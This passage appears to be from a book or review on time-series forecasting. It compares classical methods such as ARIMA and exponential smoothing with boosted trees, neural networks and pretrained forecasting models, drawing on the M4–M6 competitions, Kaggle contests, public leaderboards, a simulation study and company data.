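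### Was the M4 a fair test of neural networks?

The M4 organizers concluded that hybrids and combinations were the best route to more accurate forecasts and that single methods, statistical or machine-learning, had limited value. One objection is that the contest hardly tested modern neural networks. Only six entries relied on machine learning alone, and none was a purely deep-learning model like DeepAR or N-BEATS. The poor scores of the machine-learning entries may therefore reflect which models were entered.

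Before the M4, Smyl, a skilled specialist, had worked extensively on pure neural networks for the M3 data, but they were less accurate than Smyl's own statistical models in every category. Smyl moved to a hybrid because it worked better. This is limited evidence against pure networks, because it comes from one person's work on a data set with 3,003 series, compared with 100,000 in the M4.

Another objection is that the M4 provided no prices, promotions, weather or calendar dates, which networks can use more easily than standard ARIMA or ETS models can. In *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) reviewed six contests that, unlike the M competitions, offered daily or weekly data with explanatory variables, information on how a business's series fit together, or both. Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the identity of each series may also have favoured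 combinations, because nobody could use background knowledge to choose a model.

These limits restrict what one can conclude from the M4, but it is still relevant to the many companies that have to forecast thousands of short monthly series with little other information. The short histories cannot fully explain why the pure machine-learning entries failed, since ES-RNN trained its network on the same series and won.

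N-BEATS, a neural model introduced in 2019, uses no exponential smoothing equations and no seasonal adjustment. Both of its versions beat the OWA of 0.821 achieved by ES-RNN, Smyl's winning hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing. Combining the two versions lowered the score to 0.795, about 3% below ES-RNN's. This showed that a network could do as well on these data without a classical model, although N-BEATS still depended on combining the forecasts of many networks.

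The comparison with ES-RNN is not quite fair, because the M4's test data were already public when N-BEATS was developed. Oreshkin and colleagues chose their settings using earlier parts of each series, as a contestant would have done. But researchers who can check the test score may keep designs that happen to do well on it, and the 3% lead is small enough that this could explain part of it. This effect is much less likely to explain the 13% gap between N-BEATS and the best pure machine-learning entry of 2018.

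## The M5, the M6 and other contests since 2020

Entrants to the M5, held in 2020, knew they were forecasting Walmart's sales and received prices and calendar data as well as past sales. The M4's organizers had withheld this kind of background information. Machine-learning models took the top places in the M5, but an automatic exponential smoothing benchmark beat more than nine in ten teams. Forecasters still disagree about which result matters more.

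### The M5 and its benchmark

Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, which makes 30,490 series. Adding these up by groupings such as store, state and department gives 42,840 series in total, across 12 levels. Teams forecast the next 28 days for each product in each store, and the organisers summed these forecasts to get those for the other levels. The data also included weekly prices, events such as the Super Bowl, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food benefits.

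The contest attracted 5,507 teams on Kaggle. It scored forecasts by a weighted average of RMSSE, the scaled squared-error measure. Within each level, products with higher recent revenue counted for more, and all 12 levels counted equally. The single series of total sales therefore had as much weight as all 30,490 product series together.

The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks was ES_bu (exponential smoothing, bottom-up). It automatically chooses an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store and adds up the forecasts. It doesn't use prices, the calendar or information from other series. The table compares it with seasonal naive and the winning entry. The scores for the two benchmarks are calculated from percentages that Makridakis and colleagues report.

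| Level | Series | Seasonal naive | ES_bu | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Store | 10 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Department in a store | 70 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The winner's overall error was 22.4% lower than ES_bu's. It was less than half of ES_bu's for total sales, but only about 3% lower for single products in single stores. The other leading teams had the same pattern, improving on ES_bu by an average of 40% at the top level and 3% at the three product levels.

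### Why boosted trees did so well

The winner was YeonJun In, an undergraduate at Kyung Hee University in South Korea, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page. The winning entry used LightGBM, a fast program for boosted decision trees. A tree might predict 0.1 sales for a product that sold nothing last week, and 2 for a popular product on a Saturday. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree $f_k$ learns from the errors that the earlier ones left:

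$$F_k(x)=F_{k-1}(x)+\eta f_k(x)$$

If the forecast for a Saturday is 2 and the shop sells 5, the remaining error is 3. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, a new tree that predicts 3 for such days raises the forecast to 2.3.

YeonJun In trained 220 of these models using the Tweedie distribution, which has a spike at zero and a long right tail, much like daily sales of a slow-moving product. Each model covered a whole store, or one category or department within a store. Half forecast recursively and half directly. Each product's forecast was the simple average of six models' forecasts.

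LightGBM suited the task because it accepts prices, dates, product labels and past sales without much preparation, and has relatively few settings to tune. Kaggle users also discussed and shared it more than any other method. Makridakis and colleagues could get descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 entries, but almost all of those 17 used LightGBM.

Neural networks did nearly as well. The third-placed team averaged 43 LSTM networks, similar to DeepAR, and beat ES_bu by 20.2%. At the three product levels, these networks were slightly more accurate than the winning trees. The runner-up used LightGBM for the products and adjusted the results with N-BEATS forecasts of the higher levels. This adjustment can help with trends, because trees predict averages of past outcomes and cannot extend a rise beyond them.

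The M5 does not show how much of the gain came from using trees or networks. ES_bu was fitted to each series separately, using only its past sales, while the leading entries were trained across series, used prices and events, and usually combined several models. In a separate pair of benchmarks, adding promotions and events to exponential smoothing reduced its error by about 6%. Similar information improved ARIMA by 13%. Part of the machine-learning lead may therefore be due to the extra data, which classical models can also use to some extent.

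### The case for exponential smoothing

Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat bottom-up exponential smoothing (ES_bu). Kolassa considers this result under-appreciated and provocatively suggests using 7.5% as a rough prior probability that a new entrant will beat ES_bu. The winning entry had a lower squared error than ES_bu on 58.5% of the series, compared with the 50% expected by chance. ES_bu was more accurate than all of the top five entries on 19.3% of series.

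That last figure is higher than it may seem, because six equally good methods with unrelated errors would each come first on about 17% of series. But four of the five leading entries relied on LightGBM and probably made similar errors, and a method unlike the others will come both first and last more often. The runner-up was also unusually weak by this count. It beat ES_bu on only 6.7% of series, which Kolassa attributes to its whole-number forecasts.

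Kolassa suspects that Walmart's pricing explains much of the benchmark's success. The company keeps prices steadily low and relies little on promotions, so its sales are easier to predict from past sales alone. Most retailers run promotions that vary in price, advertising and conditions, which can cause jumps in sales that exponential smoothing cannot predict. A model with promotion data should have a larger advantage at these retailers.

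The 7.5% figure may also be low because many entries were casual. Most teams submitted only once, and some may have lost interest before improving their first attempt. Kolassa points out that testing this explanation would require checking whether teams' later submissions were better. Even if the explanation is right, it means that beating ES_bu takes more work than building a standard machine-learning program.

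Some teams also failed to select their best submission for scoring. If each team had been scored on its best submission, 12.2% would have beaten ES_bu. The percentage describes teams, whose methods are mostly unknown, so it is not the chance that a well-built neural network or tree model will lose to exponential smoothing.

The choice of weights also affected the rankings. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 entries on every series and averaged the ranks, the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th. The leading teams had concentrated on the expensive, fast-selling products that dominated the official score.

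Entrants in a parallel M5 contest submitted quantiles instead of point forecasts. Kolassa found that for single products in single stores, using the quantiles of past sales as forecasts was competitive with the top 50 entries. The organisers' ARIMA benchmark appeared to do better still, although its normal distribution can produce forecasts of negative sales.

### Five test periods instead of one

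The final M5 ranking depended on a single period of 28 days. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, repeated the test on five consecutive periods, the last of which was the official one. They tried global LightGBM models of the two kinds that the winner combined, as well as the winning combination itself. A fourth model forecast each department's sales in each store and then divided them among its products:

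| Period | Recursive trees | Direct trees | Winning combination | Department model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.617 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.632 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.509 |
| 4 (public leaderboard) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.634 | 0.576 |
| 5 (final ranking) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.518 | 0.567 |

Ma and Fildes call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery". The recursive model was by far the best in the fourth period and the worst in the fifth, so a team that chose its entry by the public leaderboard could have picked the wrong one. The fourth-placed team had seen its method do poorly in earlier periods and was surprised by its final position.

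Most of the instability came from the higher levels. When product forecasts are added up, the variance of the total error is

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)=\sum_i\text{Var}(e_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

If the forecast errors for 100 products each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 10 when the errors are uncorrelated and 33 when every pair has a correlation of only 0.1. The tree models were trained to reduce the errors of single products, so their training did not penalize errors in the same direction across products.

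Results were much steadier at the product level, where both global tree models beat linear regressions fitted separately to each series in all five periods, the recursive model by 9 to 11%. This supports learning across series, but the regression was a weak benchmark because it used no past sales as inputs. In the final period, its error of 0.953 was higher than that of ES_bu. Ma and Fildes did not run ES_bu on the other four periods, so the winner's margin over exponential smoothing could have been larger or smaller in another month.

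### The Kaggle contests before the M5

In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (2022), Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues call machine learning's victory in the M5 a first and argue that it will not happen again, since each contest has had a different winner. It was a first for the M competitions, but machine learning had already won four business forecasting contests in a row on Kaggle.

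Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed those four contests and two earlier ones:

| Contest | Series | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | 3,331 weekly | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and simpler methods |
| Walmart in stormy weather, 2015 | 255 daily | Statistical smoothing and linear regression |
| Rossmann drugstores, 2015 | 1,115 daily | Boosted trees |
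| Wikipedia page views, 2017 | About 145,000 daily | Recurrent networks |
| Corporación Favorita groceries, 2018 | About 210,000 daily | Boosted trees and networks |
| Recruit restaurant visits, 2018 | 821 daily | Boosted trees and networks |

The winner of the 2014 contest first used patterns common to the same department in different stores to remove noise from each series. Exponential smoothing of the cleaned series would have been accurate enough to win by itself. Classical models can thus also benefit from other series if someone designs a way to share the information.

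Bojer and Meldgaard offer two reasons for the change after 2015. Before then, boosted trees were new, and entrants had not yet learned to adapt them to time series. The later data also suited machine learning better because they contained many days with no sales or visits, and often included useful information about promotions, holidays or restaurant reservations.

Neural networks did not always need explanatory variables to do well. The Wikipedia contest had no useful ones but a very large number of series, and neural networks took six of the top eight places. A simpler entry, which used Kalman filters for series with a clear signal, came eighth with an error about 6% higher than the winner's. Kalman filters update a hidden level much as exponential smoothing does. In the restaurant contest, which had far fewer series, a Kalman filter came 33rd but was only 2.4% behind the winner.

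Winning entries had errors 27 to 74% lower than the better of the naive and seasonal naive forecasts. Bojer and Meldgaard did not compare them with ETS or Theta, which would have required filling in missing values first. In the M5, ES_bu was about a fifth more accurate than seasonal naive, so a large lead over a naive rule is weak evidence of a large lead over a good classical model.

### The M6: ranking stocks and funds

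The M6 ran live from March 2022 to February 2023 and had twelve four-week test periods, whereas the M5 had one. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the task, which covered 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. For each asset, teams gave the probabilities that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on, rather than forecasting its price. They also chose a portfolio.

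The forecasting score for one asset was

$$\text{RPS}=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}(Q_j-F_j)^2$$

where $F_j$ is the forecast probability of landing in group $j$ or a lower one, and $Q_j$ is 1 if the asset did so and 0 otherwise. The benchmark gave every group a probability of 20%. It scores 0.24 for an asset in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 for one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 for one in the middle, which averages 0.16.

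Of the 163 teams that entered from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat this benchmark over the whole year, and only three beat it in all twelve periods. Eleven teams beat the benchmarks in both forecasting and investment, but none improved on the forecasting benchmark by more than 2.2%. Many teams were too confident in their forecasts. Teams' effort also faded, and 39 never updated their first submission.

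The overall winner of the M6 came fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment. *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (2024) describes the winning method, which lies between a local and a global model. Each asset has its own short list of learned numbers, which a shared network, called a hypernetwork, uses to set up a forecasting function for that asset. The model can therefore forecast each asset differently while still learning from all of them.

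The M6 is weak evidence on whether classical or neural models predict a series better. An ARIMA or ETS forecast of a price does not directly give the probabilities that entrants had to submit, and stock prices are close to random walks, so their past gives any model little to use. Knowing which assets are volatile helps only a little, because those land in the top and bottom fifths more often. If an asset's true probabilities for the five fifths are 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30%, knowing them exactly lowers its expected score only from 0.188 to 0.183.

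The leading M6 teams also used a mixture of methods. Among the top 20% in forecasting, 14 teams reported using machine-learning methods, 12 reported time-series methods and three reported some use of judgement. These broad labels come from the teams' own descriptions, and "time-series" covers much more than ARIMA and exponential smoothing.

### What classical models do in contests now

Classical models now seldom win large contests on their own, but organisers still need them as benchmarks. In the M5, 48% of teams beat the naive forecast, 36% beat seasonal naive and 7.5% beat ES_bu (bottom-up exponential smoothing). Without ES_bu, hundreds of entries that did worse than this standard method would have looked successful.

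Statistical models are also used in combination with other models. ARIMA was part of the sixth-placed entry in the stormy-weather contest, although ARIMA alone had an error 17% higher than the winner's on the public leaderboard. In the M5, the 16th-placed team chose between LightGBM and a Kalman filter for each series.

Exponential smoothing can also provide inputs to another model. The winner of the Favorita contest used moving averages of past sales as inputs to tree models and neural networks. Some of these averages were exponentially weighted, which makes them the levels of simple exponential smoothing. In the Rossmann contest, one team forecast sales with ARIMA and exponential smoothing, then used boosted trees to predict the remaining errors from holidays, weather and other data. The team came 26th, and the winner beat it by 11%. The M4's winning hybrid had combined exponential smoothing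 and a neural network more closely by training them together.

Companies may also use classical models when the winning methods are impractical. Makridakis and colleagues expect retailers to adopt machine learning only if the software needs no special tuning, fits their other systems and can produce up to millions of forecasts a week at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, they suggest using the best simple benchmarks. These are cheap to run but can require more work from staff, who often adjust the forecasts for promotions.

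The loss in accuracy may not matter much for everyday restocking. A store that has none of a product left and can order it only in packs of eight will order one pack whether it expects to sell four units or six. Kolassa examined 929 products at a European retailer and found that stores could order only 18% of them singly, while the most common pack held 12. Accuracy matters more during promotions, when sales can be much larger than a pack.

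## Classical models against pretrained networks

Pretrained networks lead the public forecasting leaderboards, with automatic ARIMA and ETS far behind. The gap is much smaller on data that the networks cannot have seen. In a 2026 simulation study, automatic ARIMA beat Google's TimesFM-3 in about as many settings as it lost, and on economic data from 2025 and 2026, ARIMA had the lowest average error.

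### How the leaderboards score a model

GIFT-Eval, which Salesforce runs, has 97 tasks from seven fields, including energy, health and retail. Each task pairs a data set at one frequency with a horizon. The organisers divide an entry's MASE on each task by that of seasonal naive and take the geometric mean of the 97 ratios. They also rank all entries by MASE on each task and order the public list by average rank.

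Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) introduced a second leaderboard in *fev-bench*. It has 100 tasks, 46 of which supply extra inputs such as prices or promotions. With $E_r$ for a model's error on task $r$, $S_r$ for seasonal naive's error and $R$ for the number of tasks, the skill score is

$$\text{skill}=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{S_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

If a model has half of seasonal naive's error on one task and 80% of it on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 0.63, so its skill is 37%. The leaderboard also reports a win rate, the share of task-by-task comparisons with other models that a model wins. A model that crashes or runs out of time on a task gets seasonal naive's score for that task.

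### Where ARIMA and ETS stand

The table shows skill scores for quantile forecasts on fev-bench. The classical scores come from Shchur and colleagues, and the pretrained ones come from a September 2026 comparison by Meyer and colleagues, who developed t0.

| Model | Skill, % |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 48.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3 |
| TiRex | 42.6 |
| ARIMA | 21.3 |
| Combination of classical models | 20.7 |
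| Theta | 5.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 0 |
| ETS | −26.8 |

By these scores, TimesFM-3's quantile loss is about a third lower than ARIMA's. ETS does worse than seasonal naive, mostly because of its quantile forecasts. Its skill on point forecasts, measured by MASE, is slightly positive at 2.3%. ARIMA scores 11.6% on that measure and the classical combination 16.4%. All three exceeded the six-hour time limit on some tasks, which moved their scores closer to zero.

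Classical models also trail on GIFT-Eval, where TimesFM-3's MASE is 33% below seasonal naive's. But its data differ from the M competitions' data. Of GIFT-Eval's 55 combinations of data set and frequency, 40 are daily or more frequent and only seven are monthly or less frequent. Hourly electricity use, for example, has both a daily and a weekly cycle, but a standard ETS or seasonal ARIMA model can represent only one seasonal cycle.

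The long histories of such data also suit pretrained models. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) cut the history to 512 steps on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks, and TimesFM-3's error rose by 32%. A monthly series of 512 steps would cover more than 42 years.

### The top of the leaderboards in late 2026

By September 2026, the top ten entries on GIFT-Eval were all agentic pipelines, which select or combine several forecasting models for each series. Nine came without code to reproduce them. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) gives average ranks among 133 complete submissions later that month. STRIDE with Synapse led with an average rank of 15.1, and the EXAONE Forecast Agent averaged 19.5, so even the leader was usually not the best on a given task.

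On fev-bench, single pretrained models held the top places that month. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0 as the first five of 29 methods. The TabPFN-3.5 model came sixth, although it is designed for ordinary tables and had no special training on time series.

Differences between neighbouring places on a leaderboard mean little. Sikder and Pillutla estimated that GIFT-Eval can reliably separate neighbours in its top ten only if their average ranks differ by at least 6.8 places, while the typical gap was 0.9. Average ranks and win rates also depend on which other models are included. In October 2026, TimesFM-3 and another model swapped second and third place on fev-bench when an unrelated entry was added, though nobody had rerun either model.

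The gap between pretrained and classical models is much larger than the gaps between the leading models. On fev-bench, the smallest detectable difference between adjacent models at the top of the ranking is about 3% of the error, and TimesFM-3's lead over ARIMA is ten times that. An unlucky choice of tasks therefore cannot plausibly explain the whole lead.

### Test data in the training data

A pretrained network's training data may include the values it is later tested on, which cannot happen with a classical model fitted only to a series' past. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data sets used with 22 pretrained models and found 401. Only 6% of these had never been used to train or fine-tune any model.

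Overlap between training and test data is hard to find because people rename, rescale and resample public data. One collection of electricity readings is called "Electricity" in two archives and "ECL" in a third. In documented cases, such overlap improved test scores by more than 50%.

A network can also benefit from training data that overlaps the test period, even if it never sees the test series. In an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, a model forecast passenger numbers on Madrid's metro in 2024 after training on data from the city's buses, trains and roads. Its mean absolute error was 248 when the training data ran through the test period and 439 when they stopped before it. The bus data from those months reflected whatever had changed travel in Madrid.

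Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tried a harder case, forecasting the S&P 500 stock index in 2020. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven other stock indices but not the S&P 500. In one version, the training data for those indices ended in December 2019, and in the other it ended in December 2020. Until 1 May, during the pandemic crash, the average error was about 217 points for the 2019 version and about 190 for the 2020 version. After that, their errors were almost equal. Both experiments used models trained for the purpose, so they show that this leakage is possible but not how much it helps Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3.

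The GIFT-Eval and fev-bench leaderboards both rely on developers to report overlap between training and test data. Developers reported overlap for 17 of GIFT-Eval's 130 registered entries, none of them in the top ten. If a model trained on a task's data, fev-bench replaces its score on that task with the score of the older Chronos-Bolt. Neither leaderboard's rules cover indirect leakage.

A newer benchmark, TIME, uses 50 data sets that do not appear in GIFT-Eval. TimesFM-3's MASE on TIME is 36% lower than seasonal naive's, a slightly larger lead than on GIFT-Eval. This makes it less likely that memorised test values explain most of the lead, but the data cover 2020 to 2025, so related series from the same years in the training data may still have helped. To rule out both, a test needs data from after every model's latest training date, or newly created data.

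### Are the classical baselines too weak?

Leaderboards often use automatic ARIMA or ETS as their only classical baseline, although in the M4 competition a good combination of classical models had an error about 5% lower than the best single one. On fev-bench, the classical combination's MASE was also about 5% lower than ARIMA's. Its quantile loss was no better than ARIMA's, so using the combination as the baseline would leave most of the pretrained models' lead in place.

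Extra inputs explain little of the pretrained models' advantage either. TiRex forecasts using only a series' own past and still has a skill of 42.6%. The leaderboards therefore provide good evidence that pretrained models beat standard automatic methods on long series with frequent observations, but less evidence about short monthly series like the bicycle shop's.

### TimesFM-3 on artificial series

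Ebrahim and El-Kotory avoided contaminated test data by generating their own. They simulated nine processes at four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), with 200 series for each of the 36 combinations, or 7,200 series in total. Every method forecast the next 12 values of each series. They fixed the processes, methods and main tests before producing any forecasts.

Here is the average MASE of TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA on the shortest and longest series:

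| Process | TimesFM-3, 24 values | ARIMA, 24 values | TimesFM-3, 200 values | ARIMA, 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 4.66 | 5.28 | 4.30 | 4.20 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.32 | 2.28 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Additive Holt–Winters | 1.15 | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Level with a sudden jump | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
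| S-shaped growth | 1.14 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Intermittent demand | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

TimesFM-3 had a lower error than ARIMA on seven of the nine processes when given 24 values, but on only three when given 200. Many of these differences are too small to be reliable, since the study could rarely detect gaps below about 6%. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 of the 36 settings and significantly worse in nine. It clearly beat ETS, Theta, seasonal naive and the average of the three fitted classical models.

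The methods differed mainly in how badly they could fail. The next table shows each method's error divided by the lowest error of any method in the same setting, so the best method scores 1.

| Method | Median setting | Worst setting | Worst with over two seasonal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Combination | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
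| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

The last column excludes the 24-value series from the two seasonal processes but includes one failure caused by software. On seasonal ARIMA data with 96 values, automatic ETS had a MASE of 2.41 in Python and 1.04 in R, because the Python version estimated a seasonal smoothing weight close to zero.

Other pretrained models had higher worst ratios than TimesFM-3, at 2.18 for its predecessor TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. With randomly drawn parameters, heavy-tailed noise or outliers, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to around 1.5, while the best classical method's stayed above 2 as long as the classical methods were given the seasonal period.

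### Two cycles are too few

ARIMA and ETS performed worst on monthly series with only two years of history. On data from a Holt–Winters process, which ETS can represent exactly, automatic ETS had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3.

The AICc penalty described earlier kept automatic ETS from choosing a seasonal model for any of these series, and automatic ARIMA never chose one either. Both forecast no seasonal pattern, while the actual values rose and fell by about 10 on either side of the level. The R software failed in the same way. A forecaster who knows that the data are monthly can avoid the problem by using seasonal naive, which has no parameters to estimate.

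Much of the gap in worst ratios depends on seasonal naive being given the period. In the version with random parameters, Ebrahim and El-Kotory also had the classical methods test for seasonality instead of supplying the period. ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, but ARIMA's forecasts had not improved. The ratio fell because seasonal naive could no longer detect the season from 24 values, which made the best score in that setting much worse.

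With four or more cycles, the order reversed, and automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on seasonal ARIMA data and 4 to 12% lower on Holt–Winters data. Even seasonal naive beat TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA series at every length. Theta did badly on those series, and did worse as the history grew, because it estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history while the real pattern drifts.

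### ARIMA with the right orders

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also fitted an ARIMA model using the true orders, estimating only the coefficients. It beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 settings with ARIMA data, though most fits failed to converge in one of the 16. On AR(1) series of 24 values, its MASE was 1.35, compared with 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.49 for automatic ARIMA.

On short, non-seasonal series, ARIMA is less accurate than TimesFM-3, mainly because its selected orders are often wrong. No forecaster knows the true orders of a real series, if it has any, but an expert who chooses orders well could narrow the gap.

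### Breaks, intermittent demand and intervals

In the series with a break, the level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. A good forecast starts from the new level. All the main methods did this fairly well, and TimesFM-3 was best at two of the four lengths.

After a jump, the classical 80% intervals were far too wide, covering 97 to nearly 100% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's covered 83 to 89% and were about half as wide. The classical intervals widened because the software included the error from the jump in its estimate of ordinary noise. The noise had a variance of 4 and the jump was 20, so missing that one step by 20 adds 400/24, or about 17, to the mean squared error over 24 values.

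On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's good MASE comes from forecasting close to zero. Its quantile forecasts had a pinball loss about 15% lower than the classical models did, whose normal distributions allow negative sales. But using the quantiles of past sales as the forecast did slightly better than TimesFM-3. The simulated demand had no pattern over time, which is the best case for this method.

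Averaged over all nine processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80 and 83% of outcomes at every length, but coverage in single settings ranged from 58 to 92%. Coverage typically deviated from 80% by 4.7 percentage points for TimesFM-3, 6.6 for ARIMA and 10.1 for ETS.

### Declines that never came

TimesFM-3 lost its advantage at longer horizons. Ebrahim and El-Kotory regenerated the series with 48 future values. Over steps 25 to 48, excluding S-shaped growth, ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.41 and TimesFM-3's was 1.80. TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median setting.

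The growth process shows what can go wrong. With 200 past values, the series had already flattened out near 200 and stayed there. All three pretrained models in this test forecast a fall:

| Model | Average forecast at step 48 | MASE over 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |

The naive forecast, which repeats the last value, had a MASE of 1.11, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA. Nobody knows why the networks predicted a decline. A user can catch an error like this by comparing a long forecast with the recent level of the series.

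### Running time

Automatic ARIMA was the slowest method. On seasonal series of 96 values, it took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, compared with 0.11 seconds for ETS and 0.009 seconds for Theta. TimesFM-3 took 0.047 seconds on the same computer's processor, though with 12 threads, and 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card. For someone with thousands of series, TimesFM-3 may therefore be quicker than automatic ARIMA, even though it has 330 million weights.

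### How far the simulation carries over

Artificial series lack the holidays, recording errors and rule changes that complicate real ones. The seasonal processes all had a period of 12. Ebrahim and El-Kotory chose the worst-ratio measure after seeing the results. TimesFM-3 was also trained partly on artificial series, which may have come from some of the same processes.

To test how well the results transfer, they matched each of 1,000 monthly M4 series with the ten simulated series most like it in trend, seasonality and noise. The matches barely predicted whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better on the real series, with a rank correlation of 0.06. The simulation is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for choosing a model for a particular series.

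### Against the M4 entries

The same 1,000 series let Ebrahim and El-Kotory compare pretrained models with the entries that people submitted in 2018. Lower OWA is better, and Naive2 scores 1:

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in the M4) | 0.831 |
| Fourth-placed entry | 0.841 |
| ES-RNN (first) | 0.848 |
| Third-placed entry | 0.849 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Median of four classical models (sixth) | 0.858 |
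| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| ARIMA | 0.891 |
| ETS | 0.900 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

Four entries from 2018 outperformed every pretrained model, but TimesFM-3 came close to them without tuning to the individual series. It also beat each classical model on its own. Its lead over a simple average of three classical models was less than 1%, well within the uncertainty for a sample this size.

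These series were long, with a median of 281 months. With only the last 24 months as input, TiRex had a MASE of 1.03, TimesFM-3 1.05, the classical average 1.10 and ARIMA 1.18. With 48 months, the classical average matched the pretrained models. This agrees with the simulation, though the researchers did not test the differences for significance.

Contamination is again possible because the M4 data have been public since 2018. TimesFM-3's main training collection leaves out the monthly M4 series, but the developers have not documented all of the model's artificial data. The original Chronos trained on these series except for their final 18 months.

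### Economic data from 2025 and 2026

Ebrahim and El-Kotory used FRED-MD, a database of monthly US economic series, to rule out memorised test values. Each method received 240 months of history for 101 series, up to December 2024, and forecast January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3's documented training data end in November 2023.

Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540. TiRex and the classical average both scored 0.556, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended a recent movement much too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. Its median error, 0.426, was close to ARIMA's 0.411. All the methods except seasonal naive were statistically indistinguishable.

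This is the cleanest comparison on real data, but a small one. All 101 series cover the same 18 months of one economy, so they provide much less evidence than 101 unrelated series would. Many also follow steady trends, which suit ARIMA.

### One company's customers

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on data from their employer, an American marketplace for on-site technical work. They forecast monthly spending by 1,887 business customers six months ahead, from eight starting dates. Many customers spend irregularly, and a few large accounts dominate. The ranking used RMSSE:

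| Place | Method | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepAR | 0.806 |
| 2 | N-HiTS | 0.809 |
| 3 | TimesFM-2.5 | 0.831 |
| 4 | Moirai 2.0 | 0.833 |
| 5 | IMAPA | 0.838 |
| 7 | Three-month weighted average | 0.850 |
| 8 | Chronos-2 | 0.852 |
| 10 | Theta | 0.868 |
| 14 | ETS | 0.879 |

The top two are global networks trained on the company's own data. N-HiTS is related to N-BEATS. Two pretrained models that were not trained on this data are close behind, followed by IMAPA, a classical method for intermittent demand. The weighted average, which is closely related to simple exponential smoothing, narrowly beat Chronos-2 on this measure, but Chronos-2 was better by MASE (0.947 against 0.988).

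The company's own method took last year's figure for the same month and adjusted it for recent growth. It ranked 23rd of 25 for single customers but second of 19 for the total of all customers, where no method was significantly better. Adding up thousands of customers cancels most of their irregular swings and leaves a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. When the researchers split the total into five groups, the company's method lost most of this advantage and fell to 14th.

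The results come from one company, and the comparison left out ARIMA. The two leading networks needed more history than some customers had, so their scores cover about 10% fewer forecasts than most other models' scores. Islam and Mohammed ran the same protocol on the M5 retail data, where a similar seasonal rule ranked first for the total and last for individual series.

### Where networks win clearly, and where they don't

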